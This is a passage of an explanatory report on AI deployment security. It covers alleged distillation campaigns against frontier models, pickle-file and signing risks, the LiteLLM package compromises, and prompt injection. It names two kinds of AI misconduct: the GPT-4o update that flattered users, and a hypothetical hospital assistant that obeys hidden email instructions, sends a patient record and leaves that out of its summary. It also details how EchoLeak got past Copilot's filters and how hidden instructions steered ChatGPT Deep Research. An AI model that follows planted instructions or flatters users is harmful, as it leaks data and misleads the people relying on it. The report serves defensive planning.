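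Anthropic linked the campaigns to the companies through IP addresses, technical details of the requests and information from other firms. In Moonshot's case, details in the requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Other developers made similar complaints that month. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 requests against Gemini, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. OpenAI told American lawmakers that DeepSeek was using "obfuscated methods" to get past its defences, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026).

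The American government's fullest account is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), by the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. The agencies allege that six companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024.

| Company | What the agencies say it wanted | Exchanges with Claude counted by Anthropic |
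|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reasoning, legal tasks and writing, for R1 and V3 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Software engineering and mathematics, for its Kimi models | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Reasoning and software engineering, for M2 | Over 13 million |
| Alibaba | Software engineering and customer service, for Qwen | No figure |
| StepFun | Coding and agent work, for Step 4 | No figure |
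| Z.AI | Reasoning | No figure |

The companies allegedly reached the models through the developers' own interfaces, through cloud providers, and through services that combine many models and strip out details about the user. They also used grey-market resellers called "transfer stations", which hide where a request comes from, and they shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. If a provider blocked one route, software switched to another.

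The agencies recommend that American developers watch for suspicious accounts and patterns of use, subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, and share information with each other and with cloud companies.

China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless and said distillation was common practice, including among American companies. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.AI had not yet commented, according to AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*. In an earlier statement about Moonshot's Kimi K3, translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, the ministry said American companies had distilled Chinese models.

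The agencies say the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that this is an inference, since the agencies present no direct evidence that the state directed or coordinated the work.

### How much of rivals' progress does it explain?

The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development. Their evidence that distillation happened is stronger than their evidence that it was this important.

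Some of the detail is also wrong or badly explained. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, GPT-5 in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, though distilling GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 for those would still fall after the period they give.

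The amounts are small compared with all the text a model learns from. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, while the agencies speak of billions. But the last stages of training use far less data, and good examples can make a large difference there. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported that training smaller open models on about 800,000 examples produced with R1 had greatly improved their mathematics and coding. MiniMax's alleged 13 million exchanges would be plenty for this. DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 exchanges with Claude would contribute less, although it may have collected more from other developers' models.

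The agencies also say that DeepSeek's well-known $5.6 million training cost is misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. The figure is a poor guide to the cost of developing V3, but DeepSeek's own report said that the number excluded earlier research and experiments.

China's Commerce Ministry argues that Chinese models come out too soon after American ones for distillation to explain them. This is a reasonable objection to the claim that a company built an entire model from a rival's answers. It is a weaker objection to the claim that the company used those answers to improve a nearly finished model, because MiniMax apparently took only a day to start collecting answers from a new version of Claude.

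Training on another model's answers can also make the student model worse. In *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?*, students declined because they learned shortcuts that suited those examples, although their general abilities survived. Even Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in April that distillers could not replicate the full capabilities of American models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

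Anthropic has an interest in the answer because it supports limits on chip exports to China and argues that people wrongly take Chinese companies' rapid progress as proof that the limits don't work. Anthropic may still be right. The best test would be to train the same model with and without the distilled data, but only the accused companies could do that for these products.

Distillation probably helped some of these companies catch up faster in coding, reasoning and agent work. They would still have needed capable models of their own, a lot of computing power and skilled researchers.

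### Defences and honest users

Identity checks stop casual misuse better than organised campaigns. According to Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, intermediaries make fake identity documents and, if those fail, travel to poorer countries to recruit real people who complete the checks in person. Students, professors and hobbyists in China also buy from these intermediaries, so the market would survive without the distillers. Fraudsters often used education accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, so Anthropic has tightened its checks on all three. Honest researchers and small companies therefore have to do more to prove who they are.

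Per-account usage limits don't help much if a company has thousands of accounts. The exchanges Anthropic counted average fewer than 700 per account. Even if they had all taken place in one month, each account would have averaged about 22 a day, which is normal for an honest customer.

Providers therefore look for accounts that behave alike. DeepSeek's accounts, for example, shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times. The agencies recommend checking whether new accounts immediately use their full allowance, and comparing a customer's usage with what their subscription would normally support. By sharing data, providers can detect a campaign that looks small to each of them, but this also spreads customer information.

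Many flagged accounts are likely to be honest because distillers are rare. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, 24,000 of them fraudulent, and its detector catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 0.5% of the rest. It flags 21,600 fraudulent accounts and nearly 50,000 honest ones. The provider could ask all the flagged accounts for more evidence without doing much damage, but it shouldn't ban them automatically.

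Secretly altering the answers is more troubling. According to SecureWorld, the agencies suggest shallower reasoning, different but correct reasoning, or changes of style. They advise against telling suspected distillers, who would then switch accounts. They want providers to inform safety researchers and outside evaluators, but a provider can't always tell them apart from distillers.

Changes of style would do little harm, but shallower reasoning could be dangerous for a hospital that uses a supplier's model to draft discharge letters. The hospital sends thousands of similar requests about a narrow subject, which is part of the pattern Anthropic associates with distillation. If the supplier reduced the quality of the drafts without telling the hospital, a draft might omit a drug allergy and doctors might not notice. A hospital should ask its supplier whether this could happen, and the contract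 should require the supplier to give notice if it does.

Hiding the model's reasoning, or showing only a summary, denies distillers their most valuable material. DeepSeek allegedly got round this by giving Claude a finished answer and asking it to write out the reasoning that might have led to it. But hiding the reasoning also makes it harder for customers to find out why an answer is wrong, and for researchers to study how the model behaves.

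A watermark is a statistical pattern in word choice that someone with a secret key can detect. Researchers at Meta showed in 2024 that a student model trained on watermarked text can retain traces of the pattern. These traces could help prove distillation afterwards, but watermarking doesn't prevent it, and rewriting the answers before training may weaken the traces. The provider must also make sure the watermark doesn't make answers worse for other users.

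### Is distillation illegal?

Distilling a model with its owner's permission is legal. Without permission, it often breaks the provider's terms of use, which lets the provider close the account and perhaps sue. But the account may be in the name of an invented person or a reseller, and the company that trained the student model may be in a country whose courts won't help. The provider would also have difficulty proving how much money it lost.

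A trade-secrets claim is difficult because the provider chose to show its answers to customers. American law also allows reverse engineering, or studying a product to work out how it functions. But it treats misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret, so false identities strengthen the provider's case. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), an appeals court held that copying millions of insurance quotes from a public website could be improper even though anyone could look up a single quote. A provider could make a similar argument about a model's abilities, but no court has settled the question.

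Copyright is probably weaker. An American appeals court confirmed in 2025 that a work needs a human author, which leaves many of a model's answers unprotected. American developers also face lawsuits for training on books, art and journalism without permission. If they win by arguing that such training is fair use, distillers could make the same argument.

The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) argues that existing laws on computer fraud and trade secrets are probably not enough against large campaigns with state support. Three bills introduced in Congress in 2026 take different approaches:

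| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (House, April) | Publish a list of attackers, consider export restrictions on them and allow the president to impose sanctions |
| BLADE Act (Senate, August) | Publish a similar list and require both export restrictions and sanctions, unless the president grants a waiver |
| AI Cyber Defense Act (House, October) | Have NIST define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards for preventing them |

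The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the first bill 43 to 0, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). Johnson (2026) reports in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that the third bill has sponsors from both parties and covers attackers from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea.

The first two bills rely heavily on the developers' own terms. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), as introduced, extracting abilities from a closed American model to improve another model is an attack if the terms forbid it, even if no fake account is used. Any foreign person or organisation that does this can be an "entity of concern", even in an allied country. Read literally, the definition would include a European hospital that broke the terms by fine-tuning its own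 model on a few thousand answers from a closed American one.

The U.S. Senate's *BLADE Act* (2026) has almost the same definition, and its penalties are mandatory unless waived. Officials would presumably ignore the hospital, but a university deciding whether to publish a small distilled model might not want to depend on that. The Center for Data Innovation wants the House bill changed so that it doesn't discourage legitimate research. A requirement of deception or large scale would be a sensible start.

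### Why a duty to secure weights may not apply

A developer could protect its weights perfectly and still lose much of their commercial value through distillation. The California and Illinois clauses on weights cover only unauthorised modification or transfer. Distillation involves neither, because the student model has different weights and the original weights never leave the server. Recovering a layer through queries fits the wording better, since the attacker obtains some of the model's own weights, though in altered form.

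Article 55 of the EU's AI Act is broader because it requires adequate cybersecurity for the model as a whole. A regulator could argue that this covers the interface, particularly if distillation let someone reproduce a dangerous ability without the safeguards. But the article doesn't mention distillation, and a provider could reply that its system worked as designed and answered questions from people who lied about who they were. The query limits in the voluntary British and ETSI codes address distillation more directly.

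## How can an organisation know that the model it runs is the one it approved?

An organisation that runs a model on its own machines can compare every file it receives with a signed list from the developer, and refuse to run anything that doesn't match. A match shows who released the files and that nobody has changed them since, but it doesn't show that the model behaves well. An organisation that rents a model has no files to compare, so it depends on the provider's version labels, the contract and its own tests. Both kinds of organisation have to test each update, because even a small change can undo behaviour that staff have approved.

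For the hospital group, "the model" includes the base weights, the additional weights from fine-tuning, the tokenizer (the file that sets how text splits into tokens), the settings, the standing instructions and the software that runs them. A change to any of these can change the letters, so the group should approve and record them together.

### Model files that can run code

Many models come as pickle files. Pickle is the standard way to save objects in Python, the programming language that most AI developers use. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and some of those instructions fetch a Python function and call it. These calls normally help rebuild tables of weights, but an attacker can use them to pass commands to the operating system.

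*An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) gives the example of a model file with one extra command at the front, which deletes everything on the user's machine as soon as someone loads the file. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that malicious files on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, have stolen passwords and given attackers remote control of computers.

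Hugging Face released a safer format, safetensors, in 2022. A safetensors file starts with a header that lists the name, size and position of each table of weights. The rest of the file is numbers, which the loading software copies into memory. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so an attacker has nowhere to put a command. The CNIL recommends safetensors over pickle.

The safetensors format protects only the file that uses it. Some models also need Python scripts from the same download page, and those scripts can do anything a program can do. Developers who switch to safetensors often leave the old pickle file on the page for people with older software, so a careless user may still load it.

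### What surveys of public models have found

In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues looked at 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month each. About 44.9% contained a pickle file, and 21% offered the model in no other format. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found pickle files in only 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories.

Pickle's share has probably not fallen that far in a year, because Qin and colleagues counted only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, while the earlier survey included old ones. Developers of new models have probably mostly moved to safer formats, while many people still download older pickle files. Even among the new repositories, one pickle file had 7.2 million downloads a month.

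Most pickle files are harmless. Hugging Face's scanner rated 8,859 of the files in the newer survey and labelled 21 of them "unsafe". Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 and found nothing malicious. Most were image-recognition models that used a function attackers also use. The researchers did not inspect every file the scanner passed, so some of those could be malicious.

These results are a reason to read large warning counts carefully. *4M Models Scanned*, by the security company Protect AI, reports 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models by April 2025. The figure counts warnings, not confirmed attacks, and Protect AI sells model scanning.

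Scanners also flag harmless files and miss malicious ones. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 697 harmless files. PickleScan and two other scanners could not read seven malicious files because the attackers had packaged them in a way that machine learning software can open but the scanners can't. Qin and colleagues built a scanner that traces a file's instructions without running them, then uses a language model to judge their purpose. In a test, it caught all 92 malicious files and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. These results are much better, but the researchers assembled the test themselves and included attacks they had designed the scanner to catch.

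Another defence is to load pickle files with software that allows only approved functions. PyTorch, the most popular machine learning library, now does this by default. But Kellas and colleagues found that 15.4% of the popular pickle-only repositories they sampled had a model that would not load this way, and some other libraries turn the protection off so that their models load. Their tool, PickleBall, creates a separate list of approved functions for each library. It blocked all 84 malicious models in their test and loaded 79.8% of the harmless ones.

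The hospital can avoid most of this trouble by refusing pickle files. If it needs a model available only in that format, it can convert the file on an isolated machine with no patient data and no internet connection.

### Checking a signature, step by step

An intruder who replaces a model on a download site may be able to replace the published hash too. But they can't forge the publisher's digital signature, because making one requires a secret they don't have.

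The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a standard for signing models in June 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe how it works:

1. The developer computes a hash of every file in the release, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer.
2. It puts the hashes in a list called a manifest.
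3. It signs the manifest with a private key, which it keeps secret.
4. The hospital uses the matching public key to check that the signature belongs to that manifest.
5. The hospital computes the hashes of the files it received and compares them with the manifest.

If an attacker changes a single weight, the file's hash changes and step 5 fails. If the attacker edits the manifest to match, step 4 fails. Covering every file matters because someone could change the model's behaviour by editing only the tokenizer.

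Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the manifest and the signature are stored in one small file beside the model, so nobody has to repackage the model. At one gigabyte a second, hashing a 90-gigabyte model takes a minute and a half, so the hospital could repeat the check whenever the server starts.

Anyone can create a key and sign a model, so a valid signature proves very little unless the hospital knows whose signature to expect. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* introduces a model-signing tool in which the person checking a model enters the expected signer's identity. The hospital should take that identity from its licence agreement, since an attacker who controls the download page could change an identity listed there.

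Sigstore, an open-source project, also lets developers sign through an online account, so they have no long-lived key to lose. However, anyone who takes over the account can sign in their name.

Not every developer signs its models yet. The security company HiddenLayer, which helped write the standard, reports that NVIDIA's model catalogue and Google's Kaggle are adopting it. The hospital can use the same tool to sign the base model, the additional weights and the settings as one approved set. It can then configure its servers to start only that set, even if the developer never signed the original.

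### What a bill of materials lists

A bill of materials for a model is an inventory of what went into it. In a GitHub discussion about the signing standard, the user ralphbean lists the bill's contents as components, training datasets, foundation models and dependencies (other software that the model needs). The discussion distinguishes this inventory from a signature and from build provenance, which is a record of how the developer made the model.

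The inventory, like a record of which dataset each model was trained on, is most useful after something listed in it turns out to be bad. If a library proves malicious, the hospital can look up which of its systems include it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) similarly call for records that link each model version to its training data and to the systems that run it.

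The hospital can say exactly which letters it used, which software removed the names, which base model it started from and which version of each library it installed. It will know much less about the base model. The supplier may describe the training data only as "public web pages", which wouldn't help anyone trace a poisoned page.

### A correctly signed attack

A developer that misses a backdoor in its own model will still sign the model, and the signature will be valid. Two attacks on the software package LiteLLM in 2026 show the benefits and limits of signing.

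LiteLLM is an open-source program that passes requests to different companies' models, so it often holds the keys to an organisation's accounts with all of them. In March, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the main public store of Python packages. The code searched for passwords and cloud keys and sent them to the attackers. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the attackers probably used a maintainer's stolen account and bypassed the project's own release system. PyPI blocked the packages after about 40 minutes.

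Checking that the packages came from the official release system would have caught this attack. LiteLLM rebuilt that system and began signing its ready-to-run software images.

In October the attacker used the official system instead. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to May, when staff accidentally published a configuration file containing a master key. They noticed and removed the file but never cancelled the key. On 10 October the attacker used the key to get into an experimental tool for running AI agents. That tool held a token, which works like a password, for the account that owned all of LiteLLM's code. The attacker used this token to obtain the tokens of two engineers as well.

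LiteLLM normally required approval for a release from a special account tied to a physical device in its office. That week the company had relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker switched off a restriction on the release system, pointed the system at malicious code, started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. The official system then built and signed the malicious version.

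The package was on PyPI for just under two hours on 21 October. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports about 49,000 downloads, but the number of victims is probably lower because automated systems often download a package many times. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they could run. By 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a resulting break-in.

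The next month someone hijacked Microsoft's package for building AI agents and published two versions that stole logins in about half an hour (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*).

A hospital could have avoided both LiteLLM attacks by pinning, which means installing one exact version and changing it only on purpose. The pin has to refer to a version number or, better, a hash, rather than a label. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the labels "latest" and "main-stable" both led to infected images in October. In March, some people received the malicious code only because another program they used installed LiteLLM automatically, so the hospital has to pin such indirect dependencies too.

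Waiting a few days before installing a new version would also have worked, since others discovered both attacks within hours. This is a good default for ordinary updates, but it leaves the hospital exposed for longer when an update fixes a serious flaw. It also doesn't protect against malicious code that stays inactive for a month.

### How an update can undo tested behaviour

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the training data is harmless. Qi and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, an ordinary dataset of instructions and answers. The share of harmful requests that the model fully answered rose from about 5% to about 32%. Mixing examples of safe answers into the training data reduced the damage but did not remove it. Newer models may be less affected, but an organisation that fine-tunes one can't assume that the developer's safety test results still apply.

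A provider can also change a rented model without the customer doing anything. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Its accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51%, and the share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

The second result partly reflects a change in formatting. The June version put extra marks around its code, which the test counted as a failure even where the code was correct. The marks would still break a customer's software if it expected plain code. Similarly, a hospital's patient record system could stop finding allergies if a new version of the model put them under a different heading.

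The company that runs a model may not be running the version it names. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compared answers from 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models with answers from the weights Meta had published. At 11 of the services, the answers differed by more than chance would explain. The causes could be innocent, such as compressing the weights to save money, but customers who had tested the original would not have known about the difference.

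Organisations that rent a model should ask for a dated version rather than a name that always points to the newest one. They can also send the provider the same questions every week and investigate any change in the answers. A dated version is available only until the provider retires it, so the contract should require enough notice for the organisation to test the replacement.

### Testing, staged release and rollback

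A regression test repeats the same checks on the old and new versions of a model to find anything that has become worse, but it can find only the problems it measures. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then its main ChatGPT model, that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The results of OpenAI's standard tests and a trial with a small share of users had both looked good. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but none of the formal tests measured flattery. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

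That case is a good argument for letting a model's users veto an update based on their own impressions. It also shows why an organisation needs a rollback plan for quickly restoring the previous version. The CNIL suggests that the plan also cover how to inform the people affected and the authorities.

The hospital needs to keep the whole approved set so that it can roll back, because the old weights may not work with new software or instructions. Staff should practise restoring the set before they need to. They also need a list of the letters the faulty version drafted, since switching back doesn't correct letters already sent to patients' doctors.

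If the hospital updated the software to fix a security flaw, restoring the old version brings the flaw back. It may be safer to have doctors write letters by hand for a few days.

### Retiring the old version

Keeping old versions allows rollback but creates a privacy risk, so the hospital should set a deletion date for each version when it approves the next. It must also delete the copies on test machines and in backups. If the backups are encrypted, the hospital can destroy the key instead of searching every tape, provided that the same key doesn't protect anything it still needs. A hospital that fine-tuned a model on a supplier's platform must ask the supplier to delete its copy.

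LiteLLM's experience suggests that cancelling passwords and keys needs at least as much care as deleting files. Its staff removed the exposed file in May, but the key still worked in October.

The hospital can keep the manifest, the test results and the approval record after it deletes the weights. If a patient complains about a letter two years later, these records show which version drafted it and how that version performed in tests. The hospital can't reproduce the letter from them, so if it expects a legal claim, it may have reason to keep that version's weights longer, under the same protection as patient records.

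### When a change creates new legal duties

Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This means a change that was not planned for in the provider's original assessment and that either affects compliance with requirements such as Article 15 or alters the system's intended purpose. Neither this rule nor Article 15 applies yet.

An organisation that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. The same happens if it gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. Unlike the Commission's guideline for general-purpose models, this test has no computing threshold, so a few hours of fine-tuning or a new set of instructions could be enough.

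Under the Act, a provider whose system keeps learning can describe the expected changes in advance. If the original assessment covers those changes, they don't count as substantial modifications. Providers that retrain every month therefore have a strong reason to write the description carefully.

The Cyber Resilience Act requires some updates. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers of software and other digital products sold in the EU must fix security flaws throughout a support period, usually of at least five years, and normally provide the fixes free. They must also draw up a software bill of materials that lists at least the direct dependencies.

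Manufacturers must deliver security fixes separately from new features where technically feasible. This would help the hospital, which could install a repaired library without also accepting new weights. Separating the two will be harder when the flaw is in the model's behaviour. A developer that retrains a model to resist prompt injection may also change how the model writes letters, and nobody can separate the two effects.

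A security update that only reduces risk doesn't usually count as a substantial modification under the Cyber Resilience Act. A company that substantially modifies a product and then supplies it to others takes on the manufacturer's duties. A hospital that adapts a model only for its own wards is probably outside this rule, because it isn't putting a product on the market. Medical devices are exempt from the Act and have their own safety law.

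The GDPR requires an organisation to review its data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to people, at least when those risks change. Training on a new kind of patient data or connecting the model to another system would normally require a review, but switching to a faster version of the same software probably wouldn't.

### One update at the hospital

Suppose the developer of the hospital's base model releases a new version that is better at resisting prompt injection. The hospital's engineers download it to an isolated machine and confirm that the signature and hashes match. The release includes a pickle copy for older software, which they delete, and a short script, which they read before running it.

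They can't reuse the additional weights from the first fine-tuning, because those were corrections to the old base model, so they have to fine-tune again. The psychiatric department asks them to include its letters this time, so the hospital reviews its impact assessment. It also repeats its extraction attacks, because the earlier ones tested only the old weights.

Next, the engineers have both versions draft letters for 1,000 past patients with allergies, none of whom were in the fine-tuning data. The old version omits the allergy for two patients and the new version omits it for ten others, so the scores are 99.8% and 99.0%.

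The difference looks trivial, but it probably isn't chance. If the versions were equally good, each of the 12 disagreements would be like a coin toss. The chance of at least ten going against the new version would be

(66 + 12 + 1) / 2^12 ≈ 1.9%

The engineers find that the new version tends to leave out allergies when a letter is long. They change the standing instructions to ask for allergies first, then test again with different patients, because the new instructions might work only for the ten letters they were written to fix.

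The new version can also suggest changes to a patient's medicines. Turning this on would give the tool a new purpose and could make it a high-risk system, with the hospital as its provider. The hospital leaves the feature off and records why.

One ward then uses the new version for two weeks and produces about 20 letters a day, or 280 in all. An error that affects one letter in 500 would more likely than not fail to appear in any of them:

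(499/500)^280 ≈ 57%

The hospital therefore introduces the new version on three more wards before the rest, and doctors keep checking a random sample of letters against the patient record. The old version stays ready for three months. Then the engineers delete its additional weights and their backups and cancel the passwords it used, but keep its manifest and test results.

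## What do plugins, tools and connected accounts expose?

Each integration gives a deployed model more to read or more to do. An attacker who can put text where the model will read it may be able to use the model's connected accounts without stealing a password. The most resistant models of September 2026 withstood almost all of a large set of known attacks, but an attacking program that had practised on the same tasks still succeeded at least once in nearly every coding scenario. Attackers can also bypass the model and steal the access tokens for its connected accounts, as they did from more than 700 organisations in 2025.

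### How a model reaches other systems

A language model only turns text into more text. The software around it does everything else. When a doctor asks the hospital's assistant for a patient's latest blood test, this happens:

1. The software sends the model the doctor's request and a list of tools, with a name, a description and the required inputs for each.
2. The model writes a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format, such as the name of the record-search tool and a patient number.
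3. The software checks the call and carries it out.
4. The software adds the result to the model's input.
5. The model answers the doctor or asks for another tool.

The software can refuse a call at step 3 whatever the model has written, so this is the best place for firm rules.

Many assistants also use retrieval. Before the model answers, the software searches a collection of documents and adds the most relevant passages to the input. Anyone who can add a document to the collection can therefore get text into the model's input.

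The software usually needs an access token, like those the LiteLLM attacker stole, to open a mailbox or a patient record. Each token has a scope, such as "read this mailbox" or "read and send from every mailbox". Anyone who copies the token can normally do anything within its scope until it expires or someone cancels it, and they don't have to complete a second login step.

Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 as a standard way to connect AI applications to outside data and tools. Without it, developers would have to write a separate integration for each pairing of an application with a data source or tool. A company that wants models to use its service provides an MCP server, a program that lists the available tools and carries out calls to them. iTnews' *First malicious MCP server for AI found* reports that researchers have criticised the protocol for making security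 optional.

Tool descriptions are also a risk, because the model reads them. A malicious server could describe its weather tool as needing a copy of the user's latest email. If the assistant is also connected to a mailbox, the model may supply the email, even though the mail server is trustworthy.

### Why a model follows a stranger's instructions

Ordinary software can keep commands and data apart. A database can accept a command with a blank in it and receive the name that fills the blank separately, so it never runs the name as a command. Language models have no equivalent separation. They receive the hospital's standing instructions, the doctor's request and the text of an email as one sequence of tokens. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains that models are useful because they follow written instructions, but they can't reliably tell whose instructions matter.

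Developers label the parts of the input and train models to give a user's words more weight than text from a web page. But the labels are also tokens, and the training only makes a model less likely to follow a stranger's instructions. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

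### One email at the hospital

Suppose a ward receives an email that appears to be from a patient's daughter, asking about visiting hours. Below her question, the email contains instructions in white text on a white background for the assistant to find the patient's record and send it to "the referring clinic" at a certain address. When a doctor asks the assistant to summarise the morning's mail, it follows the hidden instructions, using its record-search tool to find the record and its email tool to send it. The summary the doctor sees mentions the question about visiting hours but not the record it sent.

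The attack needs all three parts of what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": private data, content from strangers and a way to send information out.

The hospital could stop the assistant from reading outside email. This is the hardest option to carry out completely, because staff forward these emails to each other and patient records contain letters from other clinics. It would also remove much of the reason for connecting the assistant to email.

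It could instead let the assistant read mail but not records. The attacker could then get only what was in the mailbox, though a ward's mailbox probably contains some patient details.

Or the hospital could stop the assistant from sending anything itself. The assistant would write drafts, and a doctor would check and send them. For a drafting tool, this adds little work, since doctors should read the letters anyway. The hospital must also block less obvious ways for data to leave, such as links and images that load automatically.

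Breaking the chain prevents data theft but not sabotage. A hidden instruction to leave an allergy out of a discharge letter needs neither private data nor a way to send data out, so the doctor who signs the letter still has to check it against the patient's record.

### EchoLeak and ShadowLeak

Researchers at Aim Security found all three conditions in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's emails and files. *EchoLeak* (2025) describes an attack on it. An outsider sends an employee an email with hidden instructions. When the employee later asks Copilot about something sensitive, it retrieves the email along with other material. Its answer includes an image whose web address contains the sensitive data. When the employee's browser tries to load the image, it sends that address to the attacker, without the employee clicking on anything.

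The researchers got past all three of Copilot's defences against this kind of attack. They worded the instructions as if for the human recipient, so a filter for prompt injections missed them. They wrote the link in an unusual format that the link remover didn't recognise. The browser would load images only from approved addresses, so they routed the request through a Microsoft service on the approved list.

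Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's vulnerability database rated it 7.5. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers and knew of no attack on customers, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The same paper describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw that affected ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when users connected it to Gmail. A hidden instruction made the tool search the inbox, put what it found into a web address and visit that address. The attack worked every time in repeated tests. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring only its own network and computers might have seen nothing.

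### Stolen tokens

The theft of tokens from Salesloft in August 2025 did far more known damage than either flaw, and the attackers didn't need to trick a model. Salesloft's Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Many of these companies had connected Drift to their Salesforce customer databases, so it held tokens for those databases.

Salesloft later found that an intruder had access to its code repositories between March and June. The intruder then entered Drift's cloud account and took the tokens. From 8 to 18 August, the attackers used them to export data from the customers' databases. Google's security researchers estimated that the theft affected more than 700 organisations, including several security companies. The attackers also searched the stolen support messages for passwords and cloud keys. Cloudflare found 104 of its own access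 tokens in the data stolen from it and replaced them all.

The attackers did not need to exploit a flaw in Salesforce itself. Strong passwords would not have protected its customers' data, because the tokens were valid and a supplier was storing them. Narrower scopes would have reduced the loss, as would accepting Drift's tokens only from Drift's own network addresses.

### Dishonest connectors

In September 2025 the security company Koi found what it believed was the first malicious MCP server in real use. The package, postmark-mcp, let AI assistants send email through Postmark, but Postmark had not made it. The first 15 versions worked as promised, according to Security Boulevard's *Malicious MCP Server Found Quietly Stealing Emails* (2025). The next version added one line of code that copied every email to the developer's own server. Users were downloading the package about 1,500 times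 a week, and ITPro's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails* reports that developers had built it into hundreds of workflows.

ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the package's first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September, so the package had a good record for only two days. An organisation that had pinned an earlier version would have been safe, as with the compromised software packages of 2026.

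Later attacks were more elaborate. UpGuard, a security company, describes a case from February 2026 in which a criminal operation spent three months building a fake community of developers, with five GitHub accounts and AI-generated personas. It then submitted an infected copy of a server for the Oura Ring, a health tracker, to a legitimate directory of MCP servers. OECD's *Malicious AI Agent Supply Chain Attack Exploits MCP Server Lookalikes* (2026) describes another case, in which attackers used lookalike servers to steal passwords and data over four months. A directory listing is weak evidence that a server is genuine, so the hospital should instead follow a link from the service's own website.

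### Attacks on agents in 2026

Four research teams found new ways to hijack AI agents within ten days in July 2026, Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security*. Their targets ranged from Anthropic's browser extension to an agent's memory, the notes it keeps between conversations. An instruction planted in memory can affect the agent long after it has read the page the instruction came from. That month, researchers also warned that one phishing link could have let an attacker hijack ChatGPT's tool for building workplace agents and create malicious ones, according to Fadilpašić (2026) in *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked*.

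Criminals are also interested in prompt injection. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) describes tools they were developing in August to plant hidden instructions for agents. Still, most of the public evidence on prompt injection comes from researchers, while organisations have already lost data through stolen tokens and malicious servers. A hospital with a limited budget should probably address the risks from tokens and servers first.

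### How often does prompt injection work?

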